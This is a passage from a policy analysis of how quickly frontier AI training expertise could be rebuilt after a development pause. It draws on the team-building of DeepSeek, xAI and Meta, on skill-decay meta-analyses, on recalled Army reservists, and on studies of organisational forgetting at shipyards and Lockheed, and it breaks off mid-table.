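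Conference authorship measures research output, so it includes a student who proves a theorem about small networks but misses an engineer who has kept three frontier training runs going and published nothing. NeurIPS has always drawn heavily on universities, which produced 88% of a sample of its 2017 submissions. A researcher who leaves a university for a secretive laboratory may even drop out of the author counts just as they join the pool.

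The number of developers is a closer measure of experience with large runs, but it counts each company once, whether 50 people or 1,000 took part. A company also stays on the list after the people who trained its model have left.

Contributor lists are probably the best guide to how many people could build a frontier model, although crediting is uneven. They suggest that this group grew by between 50% and 100% a year, doubling every one to two years. NeurIPS authorship is a better measure of the wider group from which laboratories recruit, which doubled about every two years.

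### How much of the pool is new

Growth this fast means that most people in the pool are recent arrivals. Even if every 2022 NeurIPS author had published there again in 2025, at least 62% of the 2025 authors would not have been on the 2022 list. Some of them had surely published elsewhere, or at NeurIPS in another year.

Li and colleagues tracked individual authors and found that about two-thirds of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had posted their first one after 2021. But roughly three-quarters of those who started posting there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. If that held for the recent arrivals, only about 17% of the 2025 authors would have been new to research. The real figure is probably higher, because the fastest-growing groups of newcomers have been those with no earlier publications and those who had published only in other fields.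 An earlier paper may also be only a year or two old, or in another field, such as medicine. The data therefore show only that the share with under five years' research experience is between a sixth and two-thirds.

Even before the boom, it was normal for a large share of authors to be newcomers. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset*, a 2022 study, shows that 59% of the people who published in computer science from 2016 to 2020 were new to the field. Many people publish once or twice and stop. Of the people who posted papers on arXiv in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025, though some may have moved to companies that publish little.

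The most productive researchers have been in the field longer. Li and colleagues split credit for each paper equally among its authors. About nine in ten of those whose shares added up to more than four papers in 2025 were already active in 2021. If laboratories are similar, a fairly small group of experienced people does much of the work, alongside many recent recruits.

Hardly anyone can have five years' experience with the largest training runs, those using at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and most people outside OpenAI have much less. GPT-4, the first publicly known model to use that much compute, came out three and a half years ago, and the work before its release might add a year.

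## New laboratories: how quickly a capable team can be formed

Most people in the pool have worked on frontier models for only a few years, so the work can't take very long to learn. This matters because losing experts delays a restart after a pause only if replacements take a long time to train. DeepSeek started with mostly inexperienced staff, while xAI started with veterans of other laboratories. Meta fell behind even though it already had a large team and plenty of money.

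### DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades with computer models. High-Flyer announced its plan to build large AI models in April 2023 and named the new company a month later. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) that hiring had begun at the end of 2022 and that the fund would lend staff until the new company had enough. He cared more about ability than experience, and High-Flyer's core technical jobs went mainly to new graduates and people a year or two out of university.

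In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang described the team behind the V2 model in much the same way. He said it consisted mostly of new graduates, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years older, and that nobody had come back from abroad to join it.

The company worked its way up through larger and larger runs:

| Model | Date | Months after May 2023 | Estimated FLOP | Authors |
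|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | 8 | 8 × 10²³ | 86 |
| V2 | May 2024 | 12 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 156 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 19 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 197 |

The dates and author counts come from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study of DeepSeek's first five papers. The FLOP estimates use the same rule of thumb as for SmolLM3. For V2 and V3, they count only the parameters used on each token, which are a fraction of the total.

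DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models. In January 2025 it released R1, a version trained to reason through problems step by step, which it said matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. During V3's training, the engineers never had to go back to a saved copy of the model, whereas Google's engineers did with PaLM.

Zegart and Johnston doubt that DeepSeek's staff were as inexperienced as people assumed. They looked up 211 of the 223 DeepSeek authors in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for the people who worked on OpenAI's o1. The median DeepSeek author had a slightly better record of consistently cited papers. But citations measure publishing, and a researcher can publish a great deal without working on a large training run. Some of the citations also result from DeepSeek's success. By the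 Hoover Institution's June 2026 update, the median had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing the company's 2025 work.

The catalogue probably also mixes up people who share a name. It links DeepSeek's authors to Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a maker of fuel cells. It shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, while the profile in ChinaTalk describes a career spent in China. So the count of 49 authors with an American affiliation at some point may well be too high.

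The same data are more useful for judging whether DeepSeek hired people who had already trained frontier models in America. Of the 65 American institutions in the study, only Google trains such models, and it accounts for one author. The data support Liang's account fairly well, although OpenAlex would miss engineers who never published and the list doesn't cover people hired from Chinese competitors.

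DeepSeek did not pay especially well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at DeepSeek between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, compared with roughly $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The company did have experience with chips. High-Flyer had about 1,000 of them in 2019 and built a cluster of about 10,000 in 2021, two years before anyone there set out to build a chatbot. Counting only from May 2023 leaves out that earlier experience.

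Inexperience also made laboratories less efficient. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. A factor of two came from the design and training of the models, and another factor of two came from less efficient use of data. A restarted laboratory with plenty of chips could tolerate that inefficiency for a while.

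### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI announced itself on 12 July 2023. Its team had worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several well-known Google systems, according to xAI's *Our Mission*. They had also contributed to μTransfer, a method for choosing settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. The company finished training Grok-0, a prototype with 33 billion parameters, 37 days after the announcement. Some of the work must have begun earlier, since preparing the data and software for a model that size would normally take longer.

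Grok-1 came out on 3 November, less than four months after the announcement, but it was not yet close to the frontier. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) reported that it scored 73% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Fortune (2023) pointed out that it was unclear whether anyone independent had checked the results. To guard against Grok-1 having seen the test questions in training, xAI also tested it on a Hungarian school mathematics exam that came out after the company had collected its training data. Grok-1 scored 59%, between GPT-3.5 at 41% and GPT-4 at 68%. This result is better evidence than the MMLU score, although xAI marked the answers itself.

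xAI took most of another year to reach the frontier. In August 2024, 13 months after the company launched, it reported that Grok-2 had passed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo in a public ranking based on users' votes. By early 2025 it had carried out the largest known training run.

All eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had reportedly left by late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining, was one of the last to go. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up, Fortune (2026) reported. He had a reason to call it a rebuild while his founding team was leaving, so the remark doesn't tell us much about the quality of the original work. But a company can clearly assemble a group of experts within months and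 lose all of them within three years.

### Meta

Meta ran into trouble despite starting from a much stronger position. Hundreds of people had worked on Llama 3, and few companies could spend as much on chips. Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but then reportedly discussed abandoning the largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed model. That summer it hired heavily from rivals for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, nine or ten months after the hiring campaign.

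Outsiders can see a laboratory's release dates more easily than the reasons for them. Interconnects inferred from the long gaps between Meta's releases that the company was still working out how to organise itself to use its talent. Google had also taken a long time, going through several reorganisations and the muddled launch of its chatbot Bard. On this account, companies can easily add people who gather data or write tests, but they can hardly expand the small group that decides what goes into the final model. Hiring more stars may even make matters worse if each expects to see their own work in that model.

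Some of the people who wrote the first Llama paper left and founded Mistral. Alessio Fanelli, an investor and podcast host, said in *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) that he thought Mistral's model was better than Llama for its size. Meta may have had the right people but organised them badly, or it may have fallen behind because they left. Either way, the experts needed little time to become productive in a new company.

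### How long it took

| | Start | Model | Months | Team size | Share with earlier large-run experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | May 2023 (first hires at end of 2022) | V3, December 2024 | 19 (about 24 from first hires) | about 150 in research and engineering | Unpublished; probably very low |
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 13 | 11 co-founders and an unpublished number of staff | Unpublished; high among the founders |
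| Meta | Hiring campaign, summer 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 to 10 (12 from Llama 4) | Unpublished | Unpublished; probably high |

The last column matters most for the effect of a pause, but it is the least reliable. None of the three companies publishes this share, so the entries are judgements based on what is known about their hiring. Meta's figure in months measures how long it took to release a new model, which does not necessarily mean it had caught up.

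If the judgements are roughly right, hiring veterans saved xAI between six months and a year compared with DeepSeek. That is surprisingly little time, given how rare companies say this expertise is. The estimate could be too low, because DeepSeek had a working cluster from the start and was an unusually good company.

People also remember these cases because the teams succeeded or the company was already famous. DeepSeek was one of seven Chinese start-ups building large models in 2024, and Liang expected only two or three of the other six to survive. Another Chinese founder, Wang Huiwen, started a model company in 2023 that soon became part of the delivery firm Meituan. A very good team with chips and money therefore needs about one to two years, and many ordinary teams would take longer or give up.

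### How methods spread between laboratories

New laboratories learn quickly, in part because they don't have to discover everything themselves. According to Epoch AI, methods spread when researchers gossip or change employers, or when outsiders reconstruct them from public information. Once one laboratory has shown that something works, others are also more willing to spend money trying it.

The clearest example comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shape of a protein, at a conference where research groups compare such programs. AlphaFold 2 won easily, but DeepMind did not publish the method until July 2021. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues set out to match it using what they had heard at the conference, five general features of the design (*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, 2021).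 They knew, for example, that AlphaFold 2 used attention and that its designers had trained the whole network together, from the protein's sequence to the final coordinates.

The RoseTTAFold team had not been told how to connect the parts, so they tried many arrangements. The first good one passed information back and forth between one track for the protein's sequence and another for a map of the distances within it. Adding a third track for the three-dimensional structure worked better. By mid-May 2021 an independent service was testing RoseTTAFold on newly solved proteins, and the program beat the other public servers in the comparison. The team's paper appeared on the same day as DeepMind's, about seven months after the conference.

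RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80 to AlphaFold 2's 90 on the conference's test proteins, where 100 is a perfect match (Epoch AI read both numbers off a chart). Baek and colleagues thought their limited hardware, 64 chips used for four weeks of training, might explain part of the gap.

However, the same laboratory had built one of the best earlier programs and had come second in the contest that DeepMind won. Its success shows how fast experts already working in a field can rebuild a method from an outline, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast people could do so if they had to learn the field first.

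Something similar happened with language models. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several laboratories followed with their own within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. OpenAI probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag would be longer than the public dates suggest.

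Another shortcut is to have a rival's model produce large numbers of answers and train on those. DeepSeek showed how little text this can take when it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, or roughly four billion tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion, solved only 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on answers from its Claude models.

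Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that laboratories can copy their way past a tenfold disadvantage in computing. Leading companies can also copy from weaker ones, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final runs. This argument concerns competition between companies with very different budgets, and it suggests that a new team would catch up sooner if someone supplied the chips, as the definition of the expertise pool assumes. The continued spending on experiments is more worrying, because it means even well-informed teams have to find out a lot for themselves.

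### What a pause would take away

DeepSeek and xAI both learned while other laboratories were training models. A pause would immediately end the chance to hire people straight from a running project, though those people would still be available, perhaps for lower pay. After a two-year pause, a new company could probably still hire experienced people, as xAI did. After thirty years, few veterans would still be working and none would have recent practice, so a restarted laboratory would have to begin more like DeepSeek, with bright graduates.

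People would also learn less through informal talk. Shawn Wang, Fanelli's co-host, told Schneider and Hauser that ideas leak out of the big laboratories at San Francisco parties, where people meet former classmates and colleagues. During a pause there would be fewer new results to leak, and if governments banned the research, discussing it might be risky.

Papers and code would survive if people looked after them. In 2023 Liang predicted that both large companies and start-ups would have their own language models within about a year, because the work rested on published papers and code. A restarted laboratory would have everything his team had read, plus DeepSeek's own papers and models, which is far more than the five features that Baek and colleagues had to work from. Its staff would also know that the goal was achievable. Old code might not run on the chips then available, but ordinary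 software engineers could adapt it.

People could also keep using existing models, at least under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Owners might restrict access to closed models, but anyone with a stored copy of an open-weight model could still run it. Training a new model on the answers of existing ones could help bring it up to roughly their standard. But Epoch AI notes that a laboratory that wants strong reasoning will probably also have to run large-scale training by trial and error, and build the software for it.

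Knowledge of large clusters is harder to preserve. Wang thought that a spy who stole GPT-4's parameters and read OpenAI's emails for months would still lack the hard-won skill of managing huge numbers of chips, and that some of this skill applies only to one data centre. Companies that served existing models during a pause would keep some of their engineers in practice. But serving a model doesn't require keeping tens of thousands of chips synchronised for months, and xAI found that rare hardware faults become routine at that scale.

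The cap determines how much a new generation could practise. DeepSeek's first large model, at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, would have been legal under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if the authorities had approved it. V2 would have been just over the limit, and V3 would have used more than three times the limit. A team could have trained the first of these three models during the pause and, at DeepSeek's pace, would have needed about another year after it ended to train the other two. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could have trained all three during the pause.

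A restart after an effective pause would be easier in one respect than anything these companies did, because they were chasing a frontier that kept moving and the pause would have stopped it. Fanelli observed in the same interview that Anthropic's founders had not matched GPT-4, even though they had not been away from OpenAI for long. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

It therefore seems a reasonable first guess, based mainly on DeepSeek, that a strong team of newcomers with good records and enough chips would take about two years to reach the old frontier. It could easily take three or four years if nobody had kept large clusters running for training. The guess also assumes that people are still available to teach the graduates the basics. DeepSeek could take this for granted because China's universities had many such teachers.

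## How fast a person's skills fade without practice

A laboratory restarting after a pause could hire new graduates, as DeepSeek mostly did, but it could also call back people who had trained frontier models before the pause, provided they could still do the work or relearn it quickly. Since the 1880s, psychologists have studied how skills fade without practice, which they call skill decay. Most of their experiments tested beginners on fairly simple tasks after days or weeks without practice, and none of the studies below tested people who train large models.

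### What the experiments found

The best-known summary is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, drew on 53 articles, most of them about laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment people practised a task, took a test, stopped practising, and later took the test again. The measure of loss is

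*d* = (average score after the break − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation of the scores.

A *d* of −1 means that someone who started in the middle of the group would now rank at about the 16th percentile of the original scores.

After removing 11 outliers, Arthur and colleagues had 178 results from 8,719 people, with an average *d* of −0.95. They found no loss when the second test came within a day. For breaks of more than a year, their abstract gives −1.4, but their table gives −1.27, based on only three results. They also write that the average person was by then performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, but this misreads *d*, which doesn't measure the share of skill lost. If scores follow a normal distribution, a *d* of −1.4 puts the average person below about 92% of the group's earlier scores.

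Later work found different amounts of loss. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010; also published as a book chapter in 2013) pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplace training. It found an average of only −0.38 and no clear linear relationship between loss and the length of the break, but it included no breaks longer than 180 days. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) gathered 457 sources on skills that involve movement, such as resuscitation, surgery and juggling. It also repeated the 1998 analysis using only skills of this kind and only studies from the same period.

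| Time without practice | *d*, all skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Results | *d*, movement skills scored on accuracy (Tatel) | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (excluding breaks under a day) | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
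| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
| Over a year | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

In the first set of results, people who had stopped practising for one to three months had lost less skill than people who had stopped for a week. Waiting longer doesn't restore a skill, so the difference must come from the studies, which tested different people on different tasks. Some of the older experiments had people memorise nonsense syllables, and Tatel suspects such artificial tasks explain much of the heavy loss in the first week. Both sets show substantial loss after six months or more, but they include very few results for breaks that long.

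### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur and colleagues found that cognitive skills faded more than physical ones (−1.15 against −0.75), and that accuracy faded about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Diagnosing a training run is cognitive work in which accuracy matters more than speed, so these results are a reason to doubt that veterans could do it well after time away. But the averages combine breaks of different lengths, so some of the difference between tasks may reflect how long people had been away.

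The evidence on open-ended work is contradictory. Arthur and colleagues found that skill at open-ended tasks, such as tracking a target or solving problems, faded faster than skill at fixed sequences, such as a pilot's preflight checks. They had expected the opposite and suspected that the mix of studies was responsible, since 85 of their 120 results for open-ended tasks came from cognitive tasks, compared with 24 of 58 for fixed sequences. Wang found that skill at fixed sequences faded more, as did skill at tasks that demanded more thought.

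More encouragingly for a restart, Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones, and real-world tasks better than laboratory ones. Accuracy fell about 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on laboratory tasks than on real-world ones. Real-world tasks also tend to be more complex, so it's hard to say whether realism or complexity matters.

A change of setting may also increase the loss. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 2.07 when people took the second test under different conditions from the first, compared with 0.94 when the conditions were the same. Only four results came from changed conditions, but an engineer who returned to unfamiliar chips and software would face such a change.

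The biggest difference between these volunteers and a frontier engineer is the amount of practice. Earlier reviewers had called overlearning, which means practising a task after first getting it right, the most important influence on how well people retain skills. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results included the information needed to test it, and the amount of extra practice varied little. They also cite a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with earlier training retained more than newcomers who had reached the same score.

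Someone who has written training code every day for five years has overlearned that skill. But they may have seen only a handful of large runs go wrong, because each run takes months and most staff joined recently. The judgement needed when a run fails would therefore probably fade sooner than the skill of writing code, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Where the forgetting curve runs out

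Tatel fitted a straight line to tests taken up to 24 months after training. For tasks scored on accuracy, the line is approximately

*d*(*t*) = −0.25 − 0.078*t*,

where *t* is the number of months without practice. It gives a loss of 1.18 standard deviations after one year and 2.12 after two. Even within that range the data are thin, since only 14 of the 493 intervals that Tatel collected were longer than a year. Tatel left two of these, of five and ten years, out of the fit because they would have distorted the monthly rate.

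Extending the line gives a loss of 4.9 standard deviations after five years and about 19 after twenty. Neither figure can be right, because Tatel estimates that the whole gain from training disappears after 15 months, when the line has fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. A loss of 4.9 would leave people far less skilled than if they had never trained.

A more sensible curve would describe the share of the original gain that remains, which can't fall below zero. The journal version of Tatel's analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of the gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of the gain in speed after about 13. Many curves pass through the first of those points. Two simple ones are

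*R*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/6.5) and *R*(*t*) = (1 + *t*)^(−0.344).

In the first curve, people lose half of their remaining skill every 6.5 months. The second curve drops quickly and then flattens out. Both are illustrations and were not fitted to the data.

| | 1 year | 5 years (outside the fitted data) | 20 years (far outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 17% of the gain left | Impossible value | Impossible value |
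| Constant halving | 28% | 0.2% | Practically nothing |
| Flattening curve | 41% | 24% | 15% |

For a pause of ten years or more, the choice of curve matters far more than the measured rate. With constant halving, almost no skill would be left within a few years, but with the flattening curve, a retired engineer would still have some to build on two decades later. There is some evidence for the flattening curve in mental work. In the military training studies reviewed in Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, people consistently lost the most skill soon after they stopped practicing, except for motor skills.

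### Former soldiers called back to work

Wisher and colleagues worked for the US Army, which can recall former soldiers in a crisis from a list called the Individual Ready Reserve. The Army called up about 20,000 of them for the Gulf War of 1990–91. Several of the same researchers had studied a sample of that group and found that, as usual, soldiers lost much of their skill early. Scores on the Army's aptitude test helped predict who would lose the most.

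When the Army recalled former soldiers, it started with those who had left within the previous 12 months, because it assumed that people who had been away longer would need more retraining. In 1993 Wisher and colleagues tested that assumption during a mobilisation exercise in Missouri. The volunteers included 99 combat engineers (the report's abstract says 76) who had left active duty between seven months and more than ten years earlier. They took a written test before and after five days of retraining. Instructors also tested them on each of 18 practical tasks immediately after the training for that task.

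The Army counted a score of 70% or more on the written test as proficient. After the five days, 75% of those who had served a full tour were proficient, compared with 53% of those whose only active duty had been their initial training. Aptitude made a bigger difference. 93% of soldiers who scored in the upper half on the Army's aptitude test were proficient, compared with 47% of the rest.

How long the soldiers had been away had no systematic effect on their first written test, their improvement from retraining or their practical tests. They may still have forgotten some of what they had learned, because everyone had been away for at least seven months and the steep early loss could have happened before the study began. If forgetting then levelled off, additional time away would have made little difference. The group with the longest absences, out of three, included everyone who had been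 away for more than four years, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference between five years and ten.

There are other reasons for caution. The soldiers were volunteers, who may have been more confident than the average former soldier. The practical tests came so soon after instruction that a soldier could have passed by copying the instructor, as Wisher and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn against applying the results beyond the procedural skills they examined. Still, the study suggests that a laboratory recalling former staff should look first at how much experience they had, and then at how long they have been away.

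### Relearning is faster than learning

A person who fails a test after a long break may need only a few days of practice to pass it. Tatel recounts the oldest evidence, which comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves. Edgar Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill practised typing daily for five months for a study published in 1913. He tested how fast he could relearn it after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80.

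In these early studies, people usually couldn't match their old level at first, but they needed much less practice to regain it than to reach it originally. The evidence for breaks of decades comes only from one person's typing, which is mostly movement. But it shows that someone who fails to perform a skill may still have kept much of what they learned.

Tatel believes the published losses are too small because researchers often average several attempts, and people relearn between the first attempt and the last. This matters a great deal for a paramedic, because a patient may not survive a poor first attempt. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying. But the same measurements overstate the problem for someone planning a restart, because a laboratory can give returning engineers several weeks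 on small models before trusting them with an expensive run.

The closest comparison to a career break in these sources is a 2018 study of trainee surgeons who had spent time away doing research. Both the trainees and their supervisors felt that complex technical skills, such as surgery, had suffered. The trainees were already well into their professional training, but the study records impressions and doesn't show how long the skills took to recover.

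Even occasional practice seems to help. Tatel found that people's accuracy fell about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when they had some chance to perform the task during the break. That difference is most of the average monthly loss. Tatel found no such difference for speed. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow small training runs, and a few of those each year might preserve a good deal of individual skill. They would do less to preserve the skills needed only for runs on tens of thousands of chips.

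Relearning also requires something to practise on and usually someone to learn from. The reservists had instructors who had never stopped doing the job. After a complete pause of twenty years, every engineer would be out of practice, and they would have to retrain one another from documents, old code and memory. Their recovery would probably be slower than the soldiers'. However, engineers who understand why a training method works may be able to reconstruct steps they have forgotten. Earlier Army research found that soldiers who understood how a communications network worked were better at retaining the complex procedures for operating it.

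### Forgetting and obsolescence

An engineer who comes back after ten years in an ordinary industry will have forgotten some of what they knew, and some of what they still remember will be obsolete because the tools have changed. Obsolescence would affect even someone with a perfect memory. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer remembers 70% of the job and 60% of that is still relevant. Only 42% of the old knowledge would then be useful. Obsolescence mostly doesn't affect the experiments above, because people return to the same task.

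A pause that froze the whole field would slow obsolescence but not forgetting, so the engineer in the example would come back with nearly the full 70%. People who return to programming after raising children or changing careers are therefore a poor guide to a pause. Their difficulties come from both forgetting and obsolescence, and a freeze would prevent much of the obsolescence.

A real pause would probably stop only part of the field. Chip makers could keep changing their designs, and companies that serve existing models would rewrite their software for the new chips. Someone who works on training runs today might then return to find that the mathematics of training had not changed but the code for splitting a run among chips was completely unfamiliar. People who had chosen the training data would have less to relearn than people who had kept the chips synchronised.

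## How shipyards and an aircraft maker forgot

Companies can lose skills too. Economists call this organisational forgetting and look for it in production costs. If a factory slows down and then needs more hours of work per unit than before, it may have lost some of its skill. The two best-known studies cover American shipyards in the Second World War and the aircraft maker Lockheed in the 1970s and 1980s. Later researchers disputed both, and estimates of how much knowledge the shipyards lost within a year now range from almost all of it to none.

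### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

Factories usually need less labour per unit as they make more of a product. The standard formula for this, the learning curve, is

*c*(*n*) = *a n*^(−*b*),

where *c*(*n*) is the cost of the *n*-th unit, *a* is the cost of the first, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). With *b* = 0.32, a common textbook value, that factor is 0.8. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512.

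Theodore Wright published the classic evidence, on airframes, in 1936. In *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, the economist Peter Thompson (2012) notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Costs can fall for reasons other than learning, such as a company buying better machines as its output grows. In an earlier review, *Learning by Doing*, Thompson (2010) concluded that prolonged productivity growth generally has some cause besides the experience that comes automatically with production.

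In the ordinary learning curve, experience is simply the number of units made so far, which can never fall. A factory that closed for thirty years would reopen exactly as good as it was on its last day. To allow for forgetting, economists replace the running total with a stock of experience that shrinks unless new production tops it up:

*E*(*t*) = *δE*(*t*−1) + *q*(*t*−1).

*E* is experience, *q* is output, *t* is the month, and *δ* is the retention rate, the share of experience that remains from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, no experience is lost and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve.

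Suppose a yard has built ten ships a month for years. Its experience settles at *q*/(1 − *δ*), the level at which each month's production replaces what the yard forgets. With *δ* = 0.96, that is 250 ships' worth. If orders then drop to two ships a month, experience falls to about 172 within a year and each ship takes 13% more hours, even though the yard has built 24 more ships. With *δ* = 0.75, experience settles at only 40 ships' worth and falls to 9 over the same year, and the hours per ship rise by 62%.

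Because researchers can't observe *δ*, they try different values, calculate the stock of experience each implies, and see which best explains the hours the factory used. This works only if output goes up and down. If something else changed when output fell, such as the product's design or the supply of parts, researchers can easily mistake the effect of that change for forgetting.

### Liberty ships

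In 1941, American yards began building Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple analysed monthly records from 16 yards, which together built about 2,700 of the ships. Economists rarely get to compare so many separate organisations making nearly the same product over the same few years.

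Argote and her colleagues related each yard's monthly output in tons to its labor hours, its number of shipbuilding berths, and its stock of experience. A stock that faded over time explained output better than a running total. In their main estimate, a yard kept about 75% of its experience from one month to the next, so only about 3% (0.75¹²) would remain after a year without production.

They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive than the early yards had, presumably because they had learned something from those yards. Once a yard was in production, though, it didn't seem to gain from what the others were learning.

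Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, made new estimates from the original wartime records in the National Archives. He found that forgetting was much slower than Argote and her colleagues had estimated, and "may well be zero". The records were detailed enough for him to correct for product mix, meaning the different kinds of ship a yard was building. Several yards moved on to other designs late in the war. Workers who switch to an unfamiliar ship need more hours for a while, and if the switch comes as Liberty production winds down, the extra hours look like forgetting. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve and examined whether forgetting was related to staff turnover.

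In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the newsletter writer kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge. Hidalgo puts the monthly loss at 15% to 25% in the 1990 study and 3% to 6% in Thompson's, and concludes that an idle shipyard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for a monthly loss of 6%, but at 3% losing half would take almost two years. Hidalgo's range for Thompson's study also leaves out the possibility that the yards forgot nothing, which Thompson explicitly kept open ("may well be zero").

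Thompson's correction seems persuasive, because he had better data on the same yards and a plausible reason why the earlier estimate was too high. But his result doesn't show that a closed shipyard would keep all its expertise, because these yards were working throughout the period, most of them as fast as they could.

### Lockheed's TriStar

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body passenger jets between 1970 and the mid-1980s. Deliveries reached about 40 a year in 1973 and 1974, then fell to fewer than ten in 1978 before partly recovering. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses the company's records of the labour that went into each plane.

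At first, the labor hours needed to build each TriStar fell steeply, as on an ordinary learning curve. But when output dropped in the mid-1970s, the hours rose again, even though Lockheed had built more planes by then than ever. An ordinary learning curve can't produce that pattern. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% of its existing experience each month, which would leave about 61% after a year (0.96¹²).

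Part of the later increase arose because Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, a shorter, longer-range version of the plane, and experience with the older versions only partly carried over to it. Benkard allowed for this separately and still found substantial forgetting.

He attributes the forgetting mostly to workers leaving or changing jobs, so a plane could take longer to build even if everyone still in the factory remembered their old work perfectly. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and many of them had found other work by the time orders recovered. Union rules also let employees with long service take over the positions of more junior ones, so a single layoff could push several people in turn into jobs they hadn't done before.

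*Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) argues that simpler causes explain the costs at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on the costs of a smaller jet, the MD-80, as economists at McDonnell Douglas. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes their two tests.

To study forgetting by individuals, Kleiner and his co-authors looked at strikes at both companies. During a strike the workers get no practice, but supervisors and managers take their places on the line, so the organisation keeps going. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The researchers took this to mean that individuals forgot a little and the organisation forgot nothing.

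Then they built a model of production that included strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance, which earlier studies had left out. Grounded airliners can disrupt production because the manufacturer may take a part an airline urgently needs from an unfinished plane. The model matched MD-80 costs closely, including a period when costs rose because the company was rapidly increasing output. When the researchers applied it to the TriStar, forgetting again played a smaller role. That result is weaker because they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

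The strike evidence is less damaging to Benkard's estimate than it looks. With a retention rate of 0.96 and the textbook learning curve, a two-month stoppage would raise the hours per plane by only about 3%, which is also a slight and short-lived increase. With a rate of 0.75, the increase would be 20%. Data from a short strike can therefore rule out very fast forgetting, but can't distinguish Benkard's rate from no forgetting. Kleiner and his co-authors think forgetting is real but most likely matters less than previous work suggested.

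### How much the retention rate matters

The table applies the published rates to a complete one-year halt in production, using the textbook learning curve. The last column is for a factory that has lost all its experience, immediately returns to its old rate of output, and needs to regain 90% of the experience it would eventually have at that rate.

| Monthly retention | Where the rate comes from | Experience left after a year | Hours per unit, compared with before | Months to regain 90% |
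|---|---|---|---|---|
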